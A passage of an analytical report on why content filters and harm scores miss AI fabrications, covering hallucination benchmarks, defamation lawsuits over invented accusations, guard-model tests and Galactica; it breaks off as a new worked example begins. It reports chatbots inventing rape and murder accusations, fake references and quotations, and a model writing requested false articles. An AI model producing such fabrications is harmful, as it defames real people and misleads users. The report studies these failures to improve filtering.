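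### How often current models state falsehoods

A filter for factual errors would hardly matter if leading models almost never made them. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests models' recall with factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

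The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This can differ greatly from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a rate of 100 percent. Readers can infer little about how often Gemini 4 Argon is wrong from its rate of 4 percent, the lowest in the test, unless they also know how often it is right.

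The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is more useful here, and it follows from the published figures if the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent correctly, so its net score of 46 implies that about 22 percent of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Writing *r* for its percentage of right answers,

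*r* − 0.11 × (100 − *r*) = 54,

which makes *r* about 59 and the percentage of wrong answers about 5. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 thus gave about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones.

Much of this gap seems to come from how readily each model declines to answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an earlier Claude model, Fable 5, showed the same pattern on this benchmark, ranking first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic likewise reported in its September card that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 when neither could look anything up, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Declining also withholds some answers that would have been right.

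The questions are deliberately hard, so models presumably make fewer errors in everyday use. Scores have also risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. The top score is now 54, on a version that omits questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version than on the original.

Another test, SimpleQA Verified, consists of short questions with a single correct answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2 percent correctly. The remaining 29.8 percent includes questions it declined, so this is not an error rate. On ECLeKTic, which draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Mythos Preview answered 12.1 percent incorrectly across 12 languages, the lowest share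 of any model compared.

Assistants that search the web can look up recent and rare facts, but they can also misread a page or choose a bad one. The EBU and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The EBU recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the free version of every assistant the same 30 news questions, with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

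The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Twenty percent had significant problems with accuracy and 31 percent with sourcing, including claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with them. For example, Perplexity's account of a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham attributed statements to a union leader and the city council under the heading "Key Quotes". The journalists could not find the council's statement anywhere, and Perplexity had reworded the union leader's.

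The results also show that assistants can differ widely in groundedness while being about equally accurate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each, but all four had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent. A company that judged the assistants by their sources would have wrongly thought Gemini far less truthful than the others.

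These rates are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. In the BBC's part of the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and much stronger models have since overtaken both. The raters also worked for broadcasters with an interest in how AI companies use their journalism, and an answer with one serious mistake counted the same as an answer with five. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 percent of 362 answers in that test to 25 percent of 237 in this one, but with so few answers, a fall of that size could be chance.

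The differences between questions may persist even if the overall rate changes. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, a fixed and widely reported number. They found such problems in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing as reports came in.

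## Statements that are false and offensive, and truths that offend

Some false statements, such as a wrong patient count or naming a former pope as the current one, offend nobody. Others are offensive, and some offensive statements are true. The table gives an example of each combination and compares two filters. The "offence filter" is an ordinary content filter for toxic and sexual text. The "perfect truth filter" is imaginary and flags all false statements and no true ones.

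| Kind of statement | Example | Offence filter | Perfect truth filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and inoffensive | An accurate summary of a council meeting | Passes it | Passes it |
| False and inoffensive | A citation of an article that does not exist | Passes it | Flags it |
| True and offensive | A slur quoted accurately from a court record | May flag it | Passes it |
| False and offensive | An invented rape by a named person | May flag it | Flags it |

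Suppose that, according to the court record, a defendant shouted a racial slur at a neighbour. The truth filter has to check whether the defendant shouted it, not whether the slur describes the neighbour. An offence filter that follows OpenAI's exemption for quoted hate speech should pass the quotation, although the tests on counterspeech suggest that real filters would sometimes flag it. Some operators, such as a primary school, may want such quotations flagged.

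The invented claim "A court found Tobias Renwick guilty of raping a colleague in 2014" contains no insult and is not meant to arouse anyone, so a filter for toxic and sexual text could reasonably pass it. A filter that reacted to the word "raping" would flag it, but would also flag accurate reports of rape trials.

The table leaves out text that makes no factual claim, such as a love scene in a novel or the insult "Get lost, you worthless idiot". Such text is neither true nor false, so even a perfect truth filter could not replace an offence filter.

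### The swap test

Changing a name can turn a true accusation into a false one. Suppose Colin Averdale murdered three women and Tobias Renwick has never broken the law:

- Colin Averdale is serving a life sentence for murdering three women.
- Tobias Renwick is serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

Like the two sentences about the sleeping pill, these are a minimal pair. All the violent words are in the part they share, so a filter that blocks the false sentence about Renwick for its violent content also blocks the true one about Averdale.

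A guard model may score them differently, either because its training data covered Averdale's conviction or because the nationality or sex that a name suggests affects the score. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when only a name changes in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*. They turned false claims that had circulated in eight regions into 440 templates, such as a request for an article stating that the HPV vaccine developed in a certain country causes infertility. They filled the gaps with names from 195 countries. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote the requested article for 65.6 percent of the prompts about the United States and 83.3 percent of those about Eswatini.

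Most of these claims are presumably false whichever country they name, so the swap changed the model's behaviour without changing whether the claims were true. Prejudice is one possible explanation. Another is that the model has more information about the United States and so detects more of the false claims about it.

In September 2026, a German court ordered Google to stop spreading an AI answer that confused two men. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in prose, linked a doctor in Aachen to criminal proceedings against somebody else. Both men were former university professors. The proceedings were real, and the court could confirm the mix-up from its own records. Google could be fined up to 250,000 euros for each violation, but it can still challenge the order.

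The court said Google could have checked the answer against the websites it drew on. Such a check would have to compare identities as well as events, because a page about the other professor could support every detail except the name.

German law treats such a statement differently when it is true. A decision summarised in Gesetze Bayern's *Resozialisierungsinteresse und Berichterstattung über lange zurückliegende Straftaten* holds that reporting a real conviction does not violate a person's rights merely because time has passed.

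### Defamation as a filter category

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, so a filter for it needs to judge both truth and harm. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the documentation for a widely used guard model, lists defamation among 14 categories and defines it as responses that are "verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation".

Meta based its categories on an early taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version with the same two conditions. It explicitly allows damaging information about living people if it appears to be true. It also allows damaging falsehoods about fictional characters and people who died at least 25 years ago.

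The defamation category covers only false statements because accurate text, such as biographies, court reports and news about failed restaurant inspections, often damages reputations too. Suppose a news chatbot makes 1,000 damaging statements about living people, 20 of them false. A filter that recognised damage but not falsity would flag all 1,000. It would catch all 20 defamatory statements but also block 980 true ones, giving it a precision of 2 percent.

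A perfect truth filter would catch the same 20 statements, along with harmless errors such as a wrong publication date. It could do this without any judgement about reputation, but the company would still need that judgement to decide which errors to deal with first.

The definition has some gaps. The word "verifiably" makes it hard to apply to an invented private act. If a chatbot writes that Renwick once hit his brother at home, there may be no record to refute it. The definition also leaves unclear how to treat a person who died ten years ago, who is no longer living but has not been dead long enough for the explicit exception. Finally, it protects only living people, so it doesn't cover a false accusation of fraud against a company.

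Applying the definition is harder still. Meta acknowledges that detecting defamation may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems for uses where accuracy on such categories is especially important. Khan and colleagues attribute most of Llama Guard 3's improvement at flagging disinformation requests to its defamation category, but note that many false claims about health or the economy fit none of the model's categories.

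### Defamation in court

A court must also consider facts that the text does not show. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a judge's opinion, lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law: the statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party, be understood by that party as defamatory, and cause injury. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

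Courts also distinguish facts from opinions. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Defeats Texas Defamation Claims in Email Integrity Attack* (2026) reports that a telecom company lost a suit against AT&T, which had accused it of illegal kickbacks. The judge found that AT&T's statements were opinions that nobody could objectively verify. A truth filter would need to make the same distinction, and the case shows that even an accusation of illegal conduct can count as opinion.

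Fortune (2025) reports that someone asked Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma made up an accusation against Blackburn, a US senator, involving a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign, and supplied links to fake news articles. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* quotes Blackburn's reply that no such accusation, person or news stories existed.

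Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but developers could still use it through other channels. Outlook Business reports that Google blamed misuse of a model intended for developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn sent a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had called the outputs unavoidable "hallucinations". She objected that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question.

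That comparison shows that Google could avoid this particular error, but not how. Gemini may have had more information, searched the web, declined to answer or had a better filter, and one question is weak evidence of how it would answer about less famous people. A filter that blocked the word "rape" would have stopped Gemma's answer, but it would also have stopped a correct answer that no such accusation existed.

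Several people and companies have sued over similar inventions. The table gives the latest reported stage of five US cases as of late 2026.

| Case | Alleged false statement | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host embezzled money from a gun rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | A conservative activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | The parties settled in August 2025 |
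| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general sued a solar company | No reported ruling on liability |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual assault and other offences | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative is serving a life sentence for murder | The plaintiff filed an amended complaint in October 2026 |

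Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT gave the invented accusation to a user who was researching a lawsuit. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) describes his early success in Georgia. He lost after both sides had gathered evidence. As Adams recounts, the Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in the user's circumstances could not have believed the accusation. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. The accusation was still false and damaging, so the filter category would cover it.

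Wolf River learned of the accusation against it when customers cancelled contracts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled with the attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says the government had never sued it. The accusation allegedly caused financial losses, but it contained no rude or violent words. Llama Guard 3's defamation category would not cover it unless it also named a living person, because the category does not protect companies.

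Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta sought more than 5 million dollars, according to Fortune. His later suit against Google relies on 22 statements from August to October 2025. According to Adams's summary, nine are allegations of sexual misconduct and four place Starbuck at the Capitol riot. Google does not argue that any of the 22 are true. Claims Journal (2026) notes that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had also allegedly offered arguments for Starbuck's execution. Those arguments, which are not among the 22 statements, are offensive whether or not they contain a factual error.

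Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to sending false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck treats its AI as unreliable about him but reliable about itself. Adams let the allegations stand because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines this "sensational" theory of actual malice.

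The admission is weak evidence. A model can invent a plausible detail such as an exact number of users, and the answer alone does not show that the model had access to any records. The two notices that Starbuck says he sent to Google's legal department before the 22 statements could be much better evidence of what the company knew, depending on their contents.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he had received a life sentence and cited Wikipedia as the source. In his complaint, Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If so, checking the summary against the cited page could have caught the error. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, but Keene has not yet proved his allegations.

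German courts have so far disagreed about who is responsible for AI summaries. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims about two publishers. The judgment, published in Bavaria's online legal database, Gesetze Bayern, forbids claims that one of them lured customers into subscription traps, ignored written enquiries and often changed its name, all of which could appear in an ordinary consumer guide.

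In the Munich case, Google argued that users could check the linked sources. Connor, a journalist at the broadcaster DW, reports that the judges treated the summary as a self-contained statement. In June a Berlin court described AI Overviews as a new format for search results, not Google's own speech. But that was a trademark case about an accurate summary, so the two courts were not judging the same kind of error. Google reportedly settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule.

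### Falsehoods about groups

Defamation categories protect individuals, so false statements about ethnic or religious groups usually have to fall under hate. MLCommons defines hate, without reference to truth, as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive characteristics.

Suppose a chatbot writes that people born abroad committed 62 percent of a city's burglaries last year, when the real figure is 6 percent. The wording is neutral enough for a police bulletin, so a hate filter may reasonably pass the sentence with either number. If the chatbot adds that foreigners are vermin, the filter should flag the passage, again with either number. The filter reacts only to the insult, although the invented statistic can encourage hatred with or without it.

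Atrocity denial is a harder case. The sentence "Soldiers killed no civilians in this town during the war" is correct about a town where no killings took place, but false and deeply offensive to survivors when it is about a town where soldiers murdered thousands of people. Changing the town changes both verdicts, because the offence comes partly from the falsehood.

A guard model is more likely to have learned the facts of a famous atrocity such as the Holocaust than those of a little-known massacre, which it may need to look up. MLCommons allows hateful views in educational material, so the model must also distinguish a textbook that quotes Holocaust denial from a chatbot that endorses it.

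### Wrong medical advice in a calm tone

Text can also be dangerous without being offensive. Suppose someone develops chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, and a chatbot kindly suggests resting for a week before calling a doctor. The advice could be fatal, because these symptoms can indicate a blood clot in the lungs, but it contains no insults or sexual content and doesn't encourage intentional self-harm.

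CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* mentions a similar case, a separate suit by a Florida man. He alleges that the chatbot's advice put him off getting medical care when he had symptoms, and that he then suffered a pulmonary embolism (a blockage in an artery of the lung) that threatened his life.

Safety categories cover medical advice, but mostly not its accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check whether an answer contains advice and a disclaimer, and not to evaluate whether the advice is correct. An answer that gives the wrong dose can therefore pass if it adds "consult a doctor", while one that gives the right dose without a disclaimer fails. The instruction is presumably there because annotators can recognise a disclaimer without medical training. As a partial exception, annotators may mark an answer as unacceptable if it calls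 a dangerous activity or object categorically safe.

Under the same rule, an answer about voting that gives the correct polling date can fail for lack of a disclaimer. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, has an elections category for factually incorrect information about how, when or where to vote. Its category for medical advice covers both correct and incorrect advice.

Medical text can also look offensive without being so. In 2025 a group of doctors asked a Frankfurt court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they complained the summary wrongly described surgeons as severing a hidden part of the penis and moving it outwards. An offence filter might flag the anatomical detail. The court considered whether the description was accurate and, according to PPC Land, found it "ultimately not false" when read in full. A truth filter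 that checked each sentence separately might have marked it false.

### One judgement or two

These cases support two opposing views. One is that factual error and offensive output overlap so much that separating them is artificial. Atrocity denial is offensive largely because it is false, and an invented rape accusation harms its victim both because it is false and because of what it alleges. Moderation practice gives this view some support. MLCommons asks annotators only whether an answer is unacceptable under any category, not which one. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a single layer of moderation tools designed to catch hate speech, medical advice and potentially misinformation.

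On the other view, the overlap shows that the same text needs two judgements. The swap test supports this view, and so do the effects of editing the text. Rewriting the accusation against Renwick in gentler language leaves it false, while replacing his name with Averdale's makes it true but no less harsh. Removing a slur from a court quotation makes it less offensive but also less accurate. If falsehood and offensiveness were one property, an edit that reduced one should also reduce the other.

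The second view is more convincing, although atrocity denial shows that judgements of falsity and offensiveness are not always independent. A filter may need the result of a fact check before it can decide whether a denial is offensive. This is a reason for the two checks to share information while keeping separate scores.

Keeping them separate also helps a company decide what to block when it is unsure of the facts. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is false, *H* the harm of publishing it if it is false, and *B* the loss from blocking it if it is true. Blocking is the better choice when

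*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

For a wrong publication date, *H* might equal *B*, so the company should block the statement only if it is more likely false than true. For an accusation of rape, *H* might be 19 times *B*, which lowers the threshold to 5 percent. If each statement has a 20 percent chance of being false, the company should allow the date and block the accusation until it has checked the name.

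## Why harm scores miss made-up facts

A company needs to estimate how likely a statement is to be false before it can weigh the harm of letting a false statement through against the harm of blocking a true one. The harm scores that developers publish for their models do not provide that estimate, and neither do most filters. Meta had this problem in November 2022 with a model that had scored unusually well on toxicity tests.

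### Galactica

Galactica was a language model that Meta built to organise scientific knowledge. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report training it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83 percent of them from scientific papers. They put special markers around each reference, so the model learned to predict which paper belonged at a given point. Larger versions did this better, but even the largest favoured popular papers. The researchers warned that the model would probably need additions before it was used in production.

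The Galactica paper reports its tests for harm under the heading "Toxicity and Bias". To measure toxicity, the researchers had the model continue 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times each, stopping after 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words. Perspective API then scored the 125,000 continuations. Galactica's were much less toxic on average than the other models', even when the prompt was toxic. The researchers also gave the model pairs of sentences and recorded how often it preferred the more stereotyped one. Galactica did so 60.5 percent of the time and OPT, an earlier Meta model, 69.5 percent, where 50 percent would show no bias.

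The same part of the paper reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for OPT, which the researchers acknowledged was still low. The paper's results showed that Galactica was polite and bad at picking out true answers. Because TruthfulQA was multiple choice, they did not show how often the model made up facts or references when writing freely.

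Vice reported that Galactica's public demo attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. A reader who recognised the name would have had some reason to trust the reference. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, found that the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) reports that users received a message that their query "didn't pass our content filters". The wording suggests an input filter, which would have blocked the query before the model wrote anything. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, according to VentureBeat (2023).

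The demo's filter missed fabrications and blocked legitimate subjects that share vocabulary with offensive text. Changing the threshold could not have fixed both problems. A more lenient filter would have allowed questions about AIDS, and a stricter one would have blocked even more medical and social research, but neither would have stopped an invented paper on an uncontroversial subject, because nothing in such a paper looks offensive.

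The filter also let some offensive output through, as the title of Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) indicates. Silicon Republic's *A galaxy of deep science fakes* describes toxic content written in measured scientific language. Perspective missed most of the politely worded hate in ToxiGen, so Galactica's low toxicity scores may partly reflect its academic tone.

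### Where the blind spot comes from

The simplest cause is that harm scores have no category for falsehood. It is not among Perspective's attributes, as *RigorLLM* (2024) lists them, or among OpenAI's categories. *BELLS* (2024) traces most filters for language models back to automatic content moderation. Moderators of a comment section mainly need to remove abuse and rarely have to check whether a cited source exists.

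Adding a category for made-up facts does not solve the problem if the people who label the training examples judge tone instead of facts. An annotator can recognise an insult by reading it, but has to search a catalogue to discover that a journal does not exist. MLCommons tells its annotators not to assess whether advice is correct. If annotators mark 1,000 courteous answers as safe and 100 of them contain invented references, a classifier trained on those labels is trained to pass fabrications in 100 examples.

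Fabrications are also easy to miss in short samples. If a model writes one invented reference for every 1,000 tokens, only about one 20-token sample in 50 would include the beginning of one, and many of those would end before the title. An insult fits easily into 20 tokens, which is about 15 words. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are also meant to provoke toxic text, whereas a request for a reading list would be much more likely to produce an invented paper.

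Some filters have a category for misinformation, but their developers often train and test them on requests for disinformation. The wording of those requests often shows an intent to deceive. A student who asks for reading on sleep wants a real article, so nothing in the prompt would indicate to a filter that the model might invent one. A company could truthfully say its filter covers misinformation even if the filter had never flagged a made-up fact.

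### An invented calculation

A single safety score can hide fabrications even when the developer has measured them. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on ten sets of 1,000 prompts. Nine sets test for different kinds of offensive output. The tenth consists of factual questions, and the company counts the answers that contain a fabrication.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
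| Offensive answers in each of the nine sets | 40 | 2 |
| Answers with a fabrication in the tenth set | 60 | 60 |
| Harm score (average failure rate, nine sets) | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Single safety score (average failure rate, ten sets) | 4.2% | 0.78% |

The harm score has improved twentyfold, but users receive as many fabrications as before. The single safety score includes the factual questions, yet it has also improved more than fivefold because those questions carry only a tenth of the weight. Even if the new version had produced twice as many fabrications, the single score would have fallen to 1.38 percent, and the company could have announced a threefold improvement in safety.

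Developers of guard models publish averages of this kind. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a documentation page for a more recent version of Meta's guard, gives a recall of 69 percent for English text, averaged over 13 equally weighted categories. Two of these categories, defamation and elections, depend on whether a statement is false. A guard that caught 81.5 percent of bad answers in each of the other 11 categories and none in these two would have the same average. The real guard presumably does better on these two, but this can't be determined from the published average.

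### Requests for falsehoods in eight languages

Khan and colleagues ran the largest test of guard models on false claims in the same study as their experiment with swapped country names. Their dataset, GlobalLies, uses 440 templates based on claims that local fact-checkers had found to be false. The researchers translated the templates into eight languages and filled the gaps with names from 195 countries, which produced 669,280 prompts. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 and agreed that only two could be interpreted as true.

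They ran every prompt through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard and the largest ShieldGemma model, which they gave an explicit rule against misinformation. The table shows the percentage of prompts each guard flagged.

| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2 | 6.1 | 42.6 | 6.0 |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 5.0 | 46.7 | 4.0 |
| French | 1.5 | 8.3 | 37.8 | 4.0 |
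| Turkish | 0.2 | 7.6 | 33.8 | 5.0 |
| Urdu | 0.7 | 10.2 | 50.3 | 3.0 |
| Farsi | 0.2 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 5.0 |
| Nepali | 0.2 | 4.0 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Igbo | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 0.0 |

Khan and colleagues credit the jump between the second and third generations mainly to the defamation category. One prompt they use to show that category's limits is for an article about a fall in full-time jobs under President Biden, a claim that defames nobody. By contrast, Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 94.3 percent of unsafe English prompts in the company's own test, which covered the guard's list of categories. The gap between 94.3 and 42.6 percent shows how much a guard's recall depends on whether the test matches its categories.

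Llama-3.3-70B, the model that received the requests, showed a similar pattern. It wrote the requested article for 41 percent of English prompts about public figures, 77 percent of those about countries and 88 percent of those about religious groups. Nearly all the claims were false, so falsity alone cannot explain the differences. The model may have refused more often when a named person could be harmed, but the templates for each group also made different claims.

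The differences between languages are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that Igbo scores low because guards are trained on little Igbo text. Of the eight languages, Meta lists only English and French as supported by Llama Guard 3, yet the guard flagged more prompts in Urdu than in either. It may have understood the Urdu prompts well, or it may flag Urdu text too readily.

Results for true claims would help to settle this, but the study reports none for the guards. If Llama Guard 3 also flagged 42.6 percent of English requests for articles about true claims on the same subjects, it could not tell true claims from false ones, despite its lead over the earlier versions. The researchers did write 400 prompts based on verified claims from the same fact-checkers, but they report using these only to test the model and a different safeguard, which searches the web.

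In that safeguard, a model turned the prompt into a search query, retrieved five documents and judged whether they supported the claim. If they contradicted it, the system blocked the request. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53 percent, more than any change of label could explain, because the system now had evidence about the claim itself. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States and remained low for searches in Igbo, which has less content on the web. The system also blocked many requests based on true claims, apparently because it treated a lack of confirmation as a sign that the claim was false.

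All of these tests used requests for falsehoods, so they reveal little about how often a guard would catch an error nobody asked for. A request usually states one false claim openly, while an invented reference may appear in the middle of a long, otherwise accurate answer. A guard that misses most open requests seems unlikely to do better with hidden errors, but only a test on answers could confirm that.

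### Guard models and wrong answers

No published test appears to measure how often general guard models flag invented references or quotations that users did not request. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) compares general guards with a specialised medical guard on 7,294 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question.

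Some of the unsafe answers contain errors that would be easy to miss. One recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and cites official US guidance in support. The patient's LDL cholesterol is 195, but the guidance excludes levels above 190. The drug may still be right for this patient, but the stated reason is wrong. The answer is polite and cites a real source, so a filter can't find the mistake without information from the guidance.

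The table gives F1 scores on three parts of the test. One part, HealthBench, covers a range of clinical answers. Another tests whether a proposed drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes, and the last tests whether a proposed drug is unsuitable for the patient's condition.

| Model | HealthBench safety | Drug interactions | Unsuitable drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
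| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.5 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 62.3 | 49.3 | 59.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.6 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| LingSante MedGuard 27B | 92.8 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

Half the answers in each part are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50. The three general guards did no better than that on drug interactions. The task may be very hard without a drug reference, since Claude Fable 5, a much more capable general model, scored only 57.2 and the specialised guard scored 59.1. The general guards' low scores are therefore not strong evidence of a weakness peculiar to guards.

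On HealthBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.6, so a model with enough knowledge could identify most of the unsafe answers. The general guards scored between 36.2 and 62.3 on the same answers. These scores appear to average the F1 for safe answers and the F1 for unsafe ones. If so, a guard that called every answer safe would score 33. Qwen3Guard scored close to that, so it probably passed nearly everything.

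The labels seem sound. Doctors reviewed 500 randomly chosen examples from the medical safety part of the benchmark and agreed with 98.6 percent of the labels. But an answer can be unsafe for reasons other than factual error, such as omitting a warning. The general guards were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on other categories, while the specialised guard was trained on examples of medical risk. The test therefore shows that general guards are unreliable judges of medical answers, but it doesn't show how much of their failure involves factual errors.

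Similar guards do far better when the danger is visible in the question. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma blocked more than 98 percent of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 percent of harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 percent. The two studies used different versions of the guards and different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a hospital that saw only the 98 percent figure could easily overestimate how well such a guard protects patients from bad advice.

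### Whether a misinformation label helps

Some newer harm taxonomies explicitly include falsehood. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model with 14 harm categories, including misinformation, which it defines as demonstrably false claims presented as fact. Read literally, this definition covers the invented article on sleep and any other factual error that can be disproved. It is considerably broader than Llama Guard's defamation category.

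The training data covered much less misinformation than the definition did. Human annotators first marked each text as safe or unsafe. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assign a harm category to the unsafe texts only, and every safe text was automatically labeled "benign". If an annotator had marked a calm answer with a made-up statistic as safe, nobody checked it for misinformation. The guard would then have learned that the answer was benign, even though it fit the guard's own definition of misinformation.

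Zaratiana and colleagues do not report a separate score for the misinformation label. GLiGuard's average F1 for judging whether model answers are harmful is 82.7, close to the best of the much larger guards in the comparison. That average is the same whether or not the harm categories contribute to the verdict. Including the categories raises the score on one set of answers and lowers it slightly on three others. GLiGuard may recognise misinformation well, but the published results provide no evidence that it does.

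The researchers' examples of errors give some reason for doubt. GLiGuard passed two disinformation requests about very well-known dangers, one for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and one for a blog post presenting anorexia as a healthy lifestyle. It also labelled a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge". A guard that relies on such cues might learn to recognise the style of conspiracy theories, but an invented citation to a respectable journal has no distinctive style to recognise.

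ShieldGemma flagged only 6 percent of the English prompts in GlobalLies and none of those in Igbo, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited demonstrably false claims. This is imperfect evidence that harm scores miss made-up facts, because a request for an article does not itself assert the claim, and ShieldGemma may have applied the rule literally. Running it on the finished articles would test that explanation.

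A label defines what a guard model should flag and gives developers a reason to collect examples, but it does not supply the facts needed to judge a new claim. Meta recommends more complex systems for defamation for that reason, and the same advice suits misinformation. A misinformation label could still be useful for sending doubtful claims to such a system, provided the company does not treat an unflagged answer as confirmed to be true.

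### The reply that harm scores do not claim to measure truth

Developers can object that harm scores were never meant to detect falsehood, so the fault lies with people who read too much into them. Galactica's developers have a good case. The Galactica paper reported toxicity and truthfulness separately, and it described a layer that verifies a model's statements as critical for production use, though it did not claim that the developers had built one.

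A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a finished product. She also said that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but the article gives no figures for this. Galactica scored five points higher than OPT on TruthfulQA, which slightly supports her claim, but that test did not involve writing references.

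Even if Pineau is right, fabricating less often would not necessarily have made Galactica safer to rely on. People are more likely to believe an invented paper from a tool presented as a scientific assistant, and the demo did little to correct that impression. In *Thread by @osanseviero*, posted on Twitter, osanseviero (2022) called for clearer disclaimers and a design that looked less like a real paper, and criticised the lack of any way for users to flag toxic or erroneous content.

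The objection is convincing for Perspective, whose attributes never included truth. It is weaker for a guard model with a category called "misinformation", because people may rely on that category to catch false claims. It is weaker still for a company that publishes a single figure for "safety", since few customers will know which failures the figure omits or gives little weight.

A developer can prevent much of this misreading by publishing a fabrication rate next to the harm score. To measure that rate for a model like Galactica, the developer would ask for several hundred ordinary literature summaries, let the model finish each one, and look up every reference in a library catalogue.

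## Checking claims against evidence and choosing the evidence

A developer can measure how often a model fabricates references by looking up several hundred of them once, and can take a week to do it. A filter for factual error has to run similar checks on every answer while the user waits. It also needs a reference source, like a library catalogue, for every subject the chatbot might discuss, so whoever runs the filter has to choose which evidence to check answers against.

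### One answer, step by step

A tourist asks a chatbot about the Orsby Bridge, an invented landmark, and gets this answer:

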